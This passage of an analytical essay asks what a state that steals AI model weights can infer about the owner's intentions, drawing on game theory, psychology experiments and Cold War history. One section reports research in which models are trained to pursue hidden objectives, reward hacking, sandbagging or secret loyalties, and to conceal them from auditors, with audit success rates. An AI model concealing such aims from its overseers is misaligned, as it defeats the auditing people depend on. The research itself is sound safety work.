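These figures assume that intolerant owners don't try to exploit the thief's reasoning. But an owner planning revenge wants the thief to relax, because a relaxed thief may keep using the same route into the owner's networks, where the owner can watch it or feed it false data. The more silence reassures the thief, the more an intolerant owner gains by staying silent. Suppose intolerant owners that have detected the theft stay silent more often, first with probability 0.55 and then with probability 0.8, which is the rate for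 tolerant owners. The table gives the probability that the thief assigns to the owner being tolerant after it observes silence.

| Probability that the owner detected the theft | Intolerant owners silent at 0.3 | Silent at 0.55 | Silent at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1 (the thief knows) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

If tolerant and intolerant owners keep quiet equally often, silence doesn't change the thief's original belief of 0.20 that the owner is tolerant, even if the thief knows that the owner detected the theft. If intolerant owners kept quiet more often than tolerant ones, with probability 0.9, silence after a known detection would lower that belief to 0.18.

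An intolerant owner that stays silent gives up a reprisal and perhaps the chance to deter the next thief, and it may face criticism at home. If these disadvantages outweigh the benefit of making the thief feel safe, some intolerant owners will protest instead of imitating tolerant ones, and silence will remain informative.

### The blame game

Edwards and colleagues analyse these costs in a model they call the blame game. An attacker decides whether to attack. If it does, it gains G, the victim loses L, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker.

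Blame hurts only vulnerable attackers. A vulnerable attacker loses l when the victim blames it, and the victim gains g, either from a counterattack or from a stronger reputation. Other attackers lose nothing, perhaps because the victim can't prove its case or has nothing comparable to strike at. A knowledgeable victim can attribute the attack and knows whether the attacker is vulnerable. A victim that blames an attacker that isn't vulnerable loses c if it is knowledgeable and a larger amount C if it is guessing. The victim also loses by saying nothing, since the public may ask why a powerful country doesn't answer an attack. That loss is N for a knowledgeable victim and a smaller amount n for one without this knowledge.

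A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker, because it gains g by doing so and would lose N by keeping quiet. If the attacker is not vulnerable, the same victim keeps quiet whenever c is greater than N. A victim without this knowledge has to rely on v, its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, and blames the attacker only if v exceeds:

v* = (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

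With invented values of 5 for C, 1 for n and 3 for g, the threshold v* is 0.5. If public anger raises n to 3, the threshold falls to 0.25, so the victim will accuse on much weaker grounds.

It can therefore be rational for a victim to tolerate an attack even when it knows who carried it out. Edwards and colleagues apply this to Syria. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria didn't immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Syria probably knew who was responsible but couldn't punish Israel, and an accusation without punishment would have made Syria look weak. By contrast, after hackers stole and leaked documents from the Democratic National Committee before the American election of 2016, growing public pressure led the American government to publicly blame Russia, although President Obama doubted that shaming would work.

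In this game, to "tolerate" an attack means only not to respond to it. None of the payoffs depends on whether the victim wishes the attacker well. The attacker can infer from silence that the victim expected to lose more by speaking than by keeping quiet, but Syria could have expected this and still hated Israel. The model also does not describe how silence changes the attacker's opinion of the victim. The two sides play a single round, and Edwards and colleagues include the consequences for later rounds in the costs of blaming.

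The game is still useful to a thief because it identifies the circumstances in which silence would be surprising. A knowledgeable victim that says nothing about a vulnerable attacker passes up g and also pays N. To explain such behaviour, one can add a term to the model: r, the value of whatever the victim would lose by making an accusation. The victim then keeps quiet only if:

r > g + N

With g at 3 and N at 2, r must be more than 5. It might be that large because the victim values good relations with the attacker or is content for the attacker to have the capability. But r might equally reflect the value of a spy whom an accusation would expose, so the attacker has to rule out other reasons for silence before it can infer tolerance.

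### What would make restraint credible

Silence is informative only if the thief knows that the owner detected the theft. The owner must also realise that the thief knows this, because an owner that thinks it appears unaware of the theft isn't keeping quiet to reassure anyone. Ebert and Schneider (2017) study firms in a similar position, which have private information and are unsure whether investors know they have it.

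A thief may learn only later that the owner had detected the theft. Jung and Kwon suggest that investors can tell that managers were withholding information if bad news breaks from another source and the managers promptly show that it is less bad than people fear. If a newspaper reported that a state had stolen five models and the owner immediately proved that it had stolen only one, the thief would learn that the owner had been investigating for some time. Kolb and Zhou give digital forensic logs as an example of evidence whose age others can verify. An owner that produced a dated record of its discovery would also show how long it had known and done nothing.

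Even if observers know that the owner detected the theft, they learn little from its silence if it had no way to respond. Restraint is most informative when the owner has a reprisal ready that would hurt the thief but do the owner little harm. A state that controls the supply of advanced chips might be in this position, because the thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. If the owner has already drafted tighter export controls and then shelves them, its inaction is harder to explain by weakness or fear of escalation.

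The thief also has to see what the owner gives up, which corresponds to g + N in the blame game. A reprisal that the owner considered in secret and dropped can't reassure anyone outside its government. Forgoing punishment is a credible signal only if an intolerant owner gives up more by it than a tolerant one would. This is often true, because an intolerant owner wants more badly to punish the thief. But an owner that intends to punish the thief later gives up much less, so the thief also needs some reason to think that the owner has abandoned the reprisal and not merely postponed it.

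A private message from the owner would make its public silence more informative. Suppose the owner tells the thief, through diplomats or intelligence officers, that it knows what the thief took and when, and that it will not retaliate. An owner planning covert revenge would usually prefer the thief to believe that nobody had noticed, because after such a message the thief would close the route it had used, search for informers and inspect the stolen model for traps. The message therefore deprives a vengeful owner of an advantage that a tolerant one doesn't need. A tolerant owner also takes a risk by sending it, because it may reveal how the owner discovered the theft.

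Making the same statement in public would require a greater sacrifice from the owner and in that respect be more convincing. But it would humiliate the thief and invite critics at home to demand a response, which might make the owner unable to keep its promise. A private statement avoids most of this pressure, so the owner also gives up less by holding back. The best compromise is probably a private message with a sacrifice the thief can observe for itself, such as the shelved export controls.

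Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tolerant owner would do both with probability 0.3 and an intolerant one with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 6, and the thief's belief in tolerance rises from 0.20 to 0.60. The thief learns far more than it could from silence alone, but the owner is no longer silent. It has used the theft as an occasion to deliberately send a costly signal.

### Tolerating a theft and using a lead with restraint

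An owner's attitude to one theft is only indirect evidence of whether it would use an AI lead with restraint. Even a restrained owner has good reasons to punish theft, and a domineering owner may leave a theft unpunished because its own successor to the stolen model is nearly ready.

Patell and Guest argue that a domineering owner gains more from calm adversaries, so it may also have the stronger motive for a muted response. The owner gives up little by ignoring the theft of an ageing model, and a public quarrel might provoke the thief into sabotage or a faster race. The thief would be most reassured when a domineering owner had most to gain from reassuring it.

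Suppose that 55 per cent of tolerant owners are restrained, compared with 25 per cent of intolerant ones. These figures are invented, and chosen to favour the idea that tolerance and restraint go together. If the probability that the owner is tolerant is 0.20, the probability that it is restrained is 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.31, the same as the rival's belief in the earlier example after the owner declined to share. If the thief learns about restraint only through what it learns about tolerance, its beliefs change as follows.

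| What the thief observes | Belief that the owner is tolerant | Belief that the owner is restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Silence, detection uncertain | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Silence after known detection | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Private message and a visible sacrifice | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Ordinary silence barely changes the thief's most important belief, which is whether the owner is domineering or restrained. Even after the most explicit forbearance, the owner is still more likely to be domineering. If domineering owners are as willing as restrained ones to overlook a theft, the last column stays at 0.31 in every row, however sure the thief becomes that the owner has forgiven the theft.

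## Experiments on unchosen transfers and on silence

The calculations so far describe a thief that reasons correctly. Real people might give an owner some credit for a model it never meant to give away, or think better of a silent victim than they should. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on mistakes similar to these two, mostly with students.

### Gifts and losses that nobody chose

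Economists disagree about what people respond to when they repay a kindness or punish a slight. In outcome-based models, people care only about how the money ends up divided, while in intention-based models they care about what the other person meant. Theft separates the outcome from the intention, because the thief has the same AI model that a gift would have brought but no kind intention to repay. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) combines the two views by making the kindness of an action depend on both its consequences and the intentions behind it.

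McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, tested the two kinds of model against each other. In a trust game, one player can leave money at stake with another, who then shares the gains or keeps them. The researchers compared how often the second player reciprocated when the first could have refused and when he had no alternative. If only outcomes matter, the lack of an alternative should make no difference. Falk and Fischbacher list the study among several whose results suggest that fair intentions play a major role in how kind an action seems.

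Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People accepted unequal offers more often when a computer had generated them at random than when another participant had made them. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, thought two flaws in the design might partly explain this result. When the offers came from people, but not when they were random, each subject had to decide both as proposer and as responder before learning which role would count. In one treatment, the experimenters also wrote the offers themselves while pretending that other participants had, and some subjects may have noticed the deception.

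Their own experiment avoided both problems, and it also let players take money from each other, which makes it more like theft. Players A and B each started with 12 points. A could give B up to 6 points, which the experimenter tripled, or take up to 6 from B. B could then reward A, giving up one point for each point A gained, or punish A, giving up one point for every three A lost. In 33 pairs, A chose freely. In another 23, the experimenter rolled two dice in front of B to decide A's move, with the odds set to match how often people had given or taken each amount in an earlier experiment. B stated a response to every possible move before learning the actual one.

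The table shows how B's response changed A's income, on average, in points.

| A's move | A chose it | The dice chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Takes 3 | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Does nothing | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Gives 3 | +2.64 | −0.30 |
| Gives 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 |

When a dice roll set A's move, the median response to every move was zero, and 30% of the B players never rewarded or punished anything. When A chose the move, every B player responded to something. Each extra point that A chose to give improved B's treatment of A by about 1.2 points. An extra point set by the dice roll improved it by 0.3 points, about a quarter as much. Falk and colleagues conclude that people care about intentions and, more weakly, about outcomes nobody intended.

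The same figures support the claim that stealing worsens the owner's opinion of the thief. A player who chose to take 6 points had 18, then lost about 8 to punishment and finished with fewer than the 12 he started with. A player who took 6 points because of a dice roll finished with nearly 17. The victims lost the same amount in both cases, but punished players much more when they had chosen to take it.

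Falk and colleagues also describe models in which players judge each other's types from their choices, as the rational thief does, and learn nothing from a random move. The students facing dice behaved almost as these models predict.

The alternatives available to a player also matter. Falk and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which the proposer could offer to keep 8 points and give 2, or choose one alternative that varied from game to game. Responders rejected the 8–2 split 44% of the time when the alternative was an equal division, but only 9% of the time when the alternative was to keep all 10. A rival that reasoned like these responders would judge an owner's decision to share an AI model by what else the owner could have shared.

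The evidence that intentions matter is less settled for kindness than for harm. Falk and colleagues list four earlier experiments that found little or no sign that intentions matter when people repay a favour. They suggest that in three of these the first players could only be more or less kind, not harmful, which made the difference hard to notice. In some of them, repaying also increased the total amount of money, which may have been reason enough to repay. According to EconPort, an economics teaching site, James Cox and Cary Deck compared trust games with control games in which a player simply divides money, and concluded that positive reciprocity doesn't explain what second players do. This is a problem for the contrast between a gift and a theft, which depends on people crediting a chosen benefit more than an unchosen one. Falk and colleagues did find that difference, but in one experiment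 with 56 people in the role of B.

They also had B respond to hypothetical moves, which one of their referees thought might bias the results. People may get angry at bad luck only when it actually happens to them, and if so, the method makes unchosen losses look more forgivable than they are. In *When Fairness Matters*, Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak (2023) ran an ultimatum game in which some offers were intentional and others were assigned by lottery. Participants were more likely to reject unequal offers in every condition, including the lottery. People can apparently resent an unequal outcome even when they know nobody chose it. Similarly, a theft that narrows the gap between two states might reduce the thief's resentment without changing its view of the owner.

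### Reading intent into assigned behaviour

The games above measure what people will pay to reward or punish, but someone can return a favour without having changed their mind about whoever did it. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked about beliefs directly. They gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by another student, and asked what the writer really thought of Castro. They told some students that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that the exam question had dictated it. A second experiment, with 97 students, repeated this with speeches for a college debate. A third, with 121 men, used recorded speeches for or against racial segregation, by a speaker from either the North or the South.

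The students did take account of choice, and in the second experiment they did so in roughly the way the likelihood ratio implies. On a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him), they rated a debater who had chosen to defend Castro at 58 and one who had done so on his team adviser's instructions at 41. Choice made almost no difference when the debater criticized Castro, with ratings of 23 for those who had chosen that side and 24 for those who had been told to take it. Most American students would have said the same, so the speech was poor evidence of anything distinctive about the speaker.

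When someone else has picked the side, it should be almost worthless as evidence of the speaker's opinion, but the students gave it more weight than that. The table shows the difference between the attitudes they attributed to speakers on opposite sides. The scale for attitudes toward segregation runs from 15 to 105.

| Experiment | Speaker chose the side | Someone else assigned the side |
|---|---|---|
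| Exam answers on Castro | 42 | 21 |
| Debate speeches on Castro | 35 | 18 |
| Segregation, Northern speaker | 52 | 30 |
| Segregation, Southern speaker | 52 | 25 |

About half of the difference remained when the speaker had no choice. The students had noticed the instructions. In the second experiment, those who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some students first had to write a speech of their own under instruction, but this did not systematically change their estimates.

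Psychologists now call this tendency correspondence bias, and it has held up far better than many findings of its period. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), in which many laboratories repeated published experiments, tested it on 7,197 people with essays about the death penalty. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour), participants rated the views of writers told to support the death penalty at 11.0 and those of writers told to oppose it at 4.5. They also expected the writers to express much the same views if they could speak freely. The earlier study that *Many Labs 2* repeated had found a large difference between the two ratings among 58 American students and a smaller, statistically uncertain one among 49 Japanese students.

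Jones and Harris give a reason to doubt that a thief would read much intent into a theft the owner never chose. Their writers couldn't choose a side but could still choose their arguments, and a reader might detect sincerity in how well they argued. *Many Labs 2* fits this account, since the bias was stronger among participants who found the essay more persuasive. Jones and Harris would have expected no effect if a speaker had merely read out a prepared text under strong pressure, and a robbed owner contributes even less to the theft than that speaker does to the speech.

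The bias is more dangerous after the theft, because the owner then has some freedom but not much. Public anger may force a president to impose sanctions whatever he thinks of the thief, but he still chooses the wording, timing and targets. A thief that reasoned like these students would treat the sanctions as a sign of what the president had wanted all along. This is the same error made by the thief that expected a restrained owner not to retaliate.

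One part of the second experiment closely resembles a muted response. Some students read a speech that gave balanced arguments for and against Castro, although the debater's adviser had told him to take one side. When the adviser had asked for an attack on Castro, the students rated the debater's attitude at about 40, roughly the same as for debaters who had defended Castro on instruction. When the adviser had asked for a defence, they rated it at 33. They took half-hearted compliance as a sign that the debater disagreed with his instructions. Similarly, a government that issues only a mild protest when everyone expects it to retaliate might seem more sympathetic to the thief than it is. The groups were small, though, with 16 students in one and 7 in the other.

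Ambiguous cases also divided the students. In the first experiment, the variance of the estimates was about ten times as large for writers who had to defend Castro as for writers who had chosen to. Some readers apparently dismissed the essay because of the instructions, and others took it at face value. There were hints that they relied on their own opinions to decide. Among the seven students in the second experiment who read an assigned defence of Castro without first having to write a speech, the correlation between their own attitude and the one they attributed to the debater was 0.93. This sample is very small, and the third experiment did not clearly confirm the result. If governments do the same, one that would use an AI lead to dominate others will tend to assume that the model's owner would too.

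### Taking silence too kindly

In theory, an audience that knows a speaker has information should assume the worst when he withholds it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what was withheld, in both their actions and their stated beliefs. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and the less scepticism a sender expected, the more reason he had to withhold unfavourable information.

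Buyers who read nothing into silence can overpay, as the apple seller example from the theory of disclosure shows. Suppose every seller has counted his apples and each box is equally likely to hold any number up to 100. These buyers pay a silent seller for 50 apples, the average of all boxes. Every seller with fewer than 50 then keeps quiet, so the silent sellers' boxes hold 25 on average, and buyers pay for twice as many apples as they get.

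A thief makes a similar mistake if it takes silence as a sign of tolerance when intolerant owners have learned to stay silent as often as tolerant ones. In the earlier example, the thief would double its belief that the owner is tolerant, from 0.20 to 0.40, without good reason. The senders in the experiment predicted the receivers' leniency well, which suggests that an intolerant owner could anticipate this mistake.

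Jin and colleagues report that the receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", so experience may help. A buyer can get that feedback by opening the box the same day, but a thief may never find out why an owner kept quiet. The senders also always had information to disclose, so the experiment can't show whether people judge silence any better when the speaker may know nothing.

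In the game in which players could take points, victims certainly knew what had happened, but at least a quarter of the B players planned no punishment even for an A who deliberately took the maximum of 6 points. Some of them may have wanted to save money, since punishing was expensive and they would never meet A again. But 21% of all B players rewarded generous moves at their own expense and never punished anyone, so concern for money can't be the whole explanation. A player who took points and went unpunished could not have known whether the victim was forgiving or just saving money.

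### From students to governments

The largest difference between the laboratory and a theft of AI weights is that no player in the dice game judges someone he has taken something from, as a thief would. Instead, B judges A after a gift, a loss or a roll. The game shows how people treat an unchosen benefit that comes by luck, but a thief has worked for its benefit and may feel entitled to it, guilty, or afraid of reprisal. Any of these feelings could affect its opinion of the owner.

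The players who watched the dice roll also knew for certain that nobody had chosen the transfer. A thief knows that nobody handed it the model, but it can't be sure that nobody deliberately left the model unprotected. Its situation is therefore more ambiguous, and the students' behaviour in ambiguous cases suggests that its advisers would disagree and that their prior opinions would affect their conclusions.

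The stakes were small. One point was worth one Swiss franc, about 65 American cents at the time, and players went home with 22 to 24 francs on average, including 10 for showing up. Governments have more at stake, which gives them more reason to think hard but also more reason to be frightened. EconPort reports that Cox and Deck traced the differences between their trust games and other researchers' to how anonymous the players were, not to the amount of money at stake. If that holds more widely, who is watching may matter more than the size of the loss. An owner retaliates or holds back in front of its voters and allies, while the students made their decisions at separate terminals.

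The players also were not experts in judging other people's intentions. McCabe and Smith (2000), in *A comparison of naïve and sophisticated subject behavior with game theoretic predictions*, compared undergraduates with advanced graduate students who had studied economics and game theory, but even the graduate students were very different from an intelligence service. An agency can assign one team to challenge another's reading and can check a theory against intercepts and informants. It also works for leaders who may have already made up their minds about the rival. The experiments give no grounds for assuming that an agency will cancel out its members' biases.

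A laboratory experiment could test the claim about theft much more directly, without any AI. Some players would receive points from a partner who chose to give them, some would get the same points from a roll of the dice, and some would take them from a partner who couldn't prevent it. A control group would have no chance to gain or lose points. Each player would then predict how their partner would use unchecked power over a third person. If theft is uninformative, players who took points should make the same predictions as the control group, and only those who received a gift should expect the partner to treat the third person better.

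## What the contents of stolen weights can show about their owner

In such an experiment, all points are the same, no matter whom a player takes them from. An AI model is different because its owner has shaped it for some purpose. The calculations so far have left out what a thief might learn by examining it. Suppose the tenant who takes her deposit from the landlord's desk also finds the notebook where he records what he did with earlier tenants' deposits. She may learn a great deal from it, and she will trust it more than anything he has told her because he wrote it for himself.

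### Signals and indices

Spence borrowed the terms "signal" and "index" from Robert Jervis, but in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguishes them by what the observer believes. For him, a signal is a statement or action meant to create an impression, so honest and deceitful states can both send it. An index is evidence that observers believe because they think the state can't manipulate it. Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up to fake. An ambassador's public assurances are signals, while his confidential letters home are closer to indices, at least for a spy who secretly opens them.

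Stolen weights resemble the letters if the owner never expected the thief to see them. The resemblance is weak for a public chatbot, because its developer knows that foreign governments can question it like any other customer. The resemblance is strongest for models that a developer uses only internally or supplies only to its own government.

The thief therefore has two pieces of evidence, the successful theft (T) and what it finds in the file (C), and their likelihood ratios multiply:

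P(T and C | R) ÷ P(T and C | D) = [P(T | R) ÷ P(T | D)] × [P(C | T, R) ÷ P(C | T, D)]

If restrained and domineering owners are equally easy to rob, the likelihood ratio for the theft is 1, and anything the thief learns about the owner's intentions comes from the stolen weights. The thief then learns nothing only if both types of owner were also equally likely to train that model.

### What a thief could look for

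Nobody can tell what a model is for by reading its billions of weights, so the thief has to run the model and study its answers or its internal activity. The thief might look for signs that the model was trained for military use. Patell and Guest note that the American government has made awards for military AI, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the stolen files could include a version adapted for the armed forces. If the owner had kept a model's existence secret, the thief might also draw conclusions from that secrecy, much as Stalin did when his allies concealed the atomic bomb.

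The thief could also test which requests the model refuses, and from whom. If the model helps anyone defend a power grid but helps only its owner's officers attack one, somebody has trained it to distinguish those officers from other users.

The most revealing discovery would be a hidden bias towards the owner's government. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor, such as a state or a company executive, without disclosure to the model's operators, auditors or users. A state that put such loyalties into models sold abroad would be preparing to use them against its customers. A domineering state seems much more likely to do this than a restrained one, so the likelihood ratio could be far from 1.

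### Experiments on finding hidden aims

To test whether such traits can be found, researchers plant one in a model and have someone else look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way a model's work is scored. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a similar game run by Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose, though a thief who has the weights has more access than that.

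Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the test thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

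| What the investigator could do besides chatting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Supply the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods all take the model out of its usual role. A company can block these methods in its own service but can't stop a thief from using them. In one case, the researchers had trained a model to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A thief could also have a stolen model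 write users' messages and check whether any of those users claim to be generals.

A thief, unlike a customer, can also examine a model's internal activity, but this access helped less. Tools that use it raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models to investigate, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on those trained most effectively not to confess. The adjustment for honesty backfired because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues also list secret loyalty among the behaviours that ordinary questioning often fails to reveal at all.

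A thief can learn much more from a stolen model if it also has the earlier version that the owner modified to make it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary web text to models before and after extra training on a narrow subject. They averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens (words or parts of words) and translated it into words. They also magnified this difference and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. The results resembled the training material, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to fill its answers with recipes.

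An AI investigator given these results identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best investigator that could only question the models. It did less well on specifics, scoring at least four out of five for only 30% of the models.

The traces seem to come from the narrowness of the training. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or none, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow material mostly removed them. A thief that had also stolen the general version of a model might therefore find traces in a specialised military version, but a disposition that the owner had instilled through broad training would be much harder to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that earlier comparisons of this kind fail to isolate the unusual behaviour auditors want to find. It proposes keeping only the dominant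 direction of change in the weights, because it finds that the effects of extra training are concentrated there.

Loyalties that appear only under particular conditions are even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to favour one politician only under such conditions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, auditors who saw only inputs and outputs, and knew no more than real auditors would, couldn't tell these models from ordinary ones. Direct interrogation never worked, even when the auditors knew the loyalty's broad structure. Extreme prompts also produced loyal-looking answers from models without this training, in 70% of cases for the smallest model. Lamerton reports that monitoring the training data did detect the loyalties, but a thief that has copied only the weights doesn't have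 that data.

Finding a secret loyalty in a stolen model is weaker evidence about the owner's intentions when the audit is unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a domineering owner would have built a secret loyalty into its models with probability 0.25, and a restrained owner with probability 0.05. A thief initially puts the probability that the owner is restrained at 0.31. If it is certain that it has found a secret loyalty, it should lower that probability to 0.08. But if its audit detects only half of real loyalties and reports one a fifth of the time when there is none, a positive result should lower the probability only to 0.26, and a clean result should raise it to 0.33.

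An intelligence service might do better than these experiments suggest. The investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, whereas a state could assign a team of specialists to one stolen file for months. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. A thief would also have no one to tell it which of its ten guesses was right.

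### Traits that either type of owner might leave

Even a perfect audit would mostly uncover the results of commercial training. A company trains its model to be useful and inoffensive to paying customers, whatever its government would do with an AI lead. Evidence of military training would add little, because restrained states have armies too. If a restrained owner would have a military version with probability 0.8 and a domineering owner with probability 0.9, finding a military version lowers the thief's probability that the owner is restrained from 0.31 to 0.29. The details of the training might be more informative. For example, an ordinary need for defence is a better explanation for training a model to manage supplies than for training it to plan a disarming first strike.

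A model's refusals may reflect what the company wants and so obscure what the government wants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* discusses a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and whether AI companies should only supply reliable tools for the government to use as it sees fit or should also help decide which uses are acceptable. A thief that found that a model refused to help with some military task might conclude that the state objected to the task, when its officials were trying to overrule the company's objection.

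Dangerous abilities are poor evidence of hostile intent because they can emerge without anyone seeking them. Patell and Guest point out that the skills most relevant to dominating other states may develop as a by-product of general progress, so a developer that did not want them would have to remove or suppress them deliberately. It would therefore be more surprising for an otherwise excellent model to lack these skills than to have them, though the developer might have removed them only out of fear of terrorist misuse or lawsuits.

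A bias towards the owner can also arise by accident. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes behaviour in an xAI model that looked like an undisclosed loyalty, and reports that xAI called it unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. Even a hidden trigger that someone clearly planted may have been meant for protection, so a thief that found one might have trouble telling whether it was meant to prevent theft or to do harm. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, discuss "positive backdoors", some researchers' name for secret behaviours that their makers present as defences for models that could be stolen or misused. They want researchers to drop that label and presume such defences insecure until rigorous tests show otherwise.

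Because there is so much room for interpretation, the conclusion may depend on who reads the audit. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests influence which signs of an adversary's intentions observers find credible, and predicts that political leaders and intelligence services will differ in which signs they trust. An agency that has spent years stealing a model has an interest in believing that the model's contents matter, while the country's president may care more about how the other president behaved at their last meeting.

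### Planted files

An index is convincing only while the observer thinks nobody has tampered with it. Snyder notes that Jervis himself examined how actors manipulate indices. An owner that expects a theft could leave a doctored model for the thief to find, as the United States left flawed technology for Soviet agents in the Farewell affair.

Training a convincing leading model from scratch just to have it stolen would be extremely expensive, but altering a real one costs little. In one of their two methods, Sheshadri and colleagues gave a model a new behaviour with only 6,000 example conversations, half of them ordinary ones included to keep the rest of its behaviour normal. Minder and colleagues' comparison might expose such narrow training, but an owner that knew of the method could mix in unrelated text to make the training harder to detect. An owner that wanted to dominate other states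 could use such training to produce a copy that seemed to respect their independence.

The thief can partly guard against a planted model by checking whether the owner's staff actually use it and comparing the file with copies from other parts of the network. A file from a system that the owner uses every day and that took years to penetrate deserves more trust than one from a poorly guarded server. But an owner gains more from planting a model as rivals rely more on stolen models as evidence of intentions.

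### Respect for sovereignty in a model specification

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could add a clause to theirs on respecting other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Patell and Guest think the clause would signal that the United States still valued sovereignty, even if Americans could easily get around it. They think the signal would be stronger if institutional rules made the clause hard to remove. In a much more ambitious version, every American model would always refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty. They doubt that this is feasible and aren't sure it is desirable.

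A published specification is a signal in Jervis's sense, and a domineering state could easily copy it. A stolen model could be better evidence because it would show whether the developer had done the training it described, even in versions no outsider was supposed to see. Suppose a rival steals the model the Pentagon uses, poses as an American general, and asks for a plan to overthrow a foreign government. If the model refuses, the rival has found a restriction that would hinder a domineering owner.

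As an illustration with invented numbers, a rival might initially put the probability that the owner is restrained at 0.31. If a restrained owner would publish such a specification with probability 0.6 and a domineering one with probability 0.5, publication raises the rival's estimate only to 0.35. If the stolen military model would refuse with probability 0.3 under a restrained owner and 0.1 under a domineering one, a refusal raises the estimate from 0.31 to 0.57, and compliance lowers it only to 0.26. Compliance is weak evidence because training often fails to produce the behaviour a developer wants, and even a restrained government may not want its own armed forces' model to refuse orders.

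The rise to 0.57 depends on the refusal limiting what the owner can do, and it may not. The owner can remove a model's refusals as easily as a thief can, and Patell and Guest note that this is cheap. The owner could already have an unrestricted copy or make one later. To reassure its adversaries, the United States would have to show that nobody had altered the model since the theft and that it had no other highly capable models they didn't know about, and a stolen copy can't show either. The restriction would also have to survive in the model's successors, which Patell and Guest expect to be even harder because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation.

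The published document has the advantage that other governments and the American public can hold its authors to it. Patell and Guest think breaking it would do some damage to America's reputation, though they doubt this would be enough to deter a state on the verge of dominance. The owner of a stolen model, by contrast, can retrain it without breaking any promise to the thief.

A rival would learn most from having both, because it could compare what the owner promised with what it did. An owner that wanted to be believed could allow the same comparison without a theft by letting the rival's inspectors test its internal models under supervision. The owner would risk exposing some of its secrets, and it would have more to hide if it were domineering.

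## Soviet copying of the B-29 and the atomic bomb

In the 1940s the Soviet Union obtained a long-range bomber and the atomic bomb, both of which the United States had declined to share. Soviet documents and memoirs show some of what Stalin and his colleagues concluded about American aims, and why.

### The bombers at Vladivostok

The Boeing B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. It cost about $3 billion to develop and build, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviet Union had almost nothing comparable. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* cites an estimate that in the spring of 1945 the Soviets had as many as 15,000 operational aircraft but only 32 serviceable four-engine bombers.

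Stalin asked for heavy bombers three times under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime military aid. The United States refused each time, although it supplied many fighters, transports and medium bombers. In 1943 Soviet officials tried to slip the B-29 into a long list of other aircraft, which amused the Americans who turned the request down.

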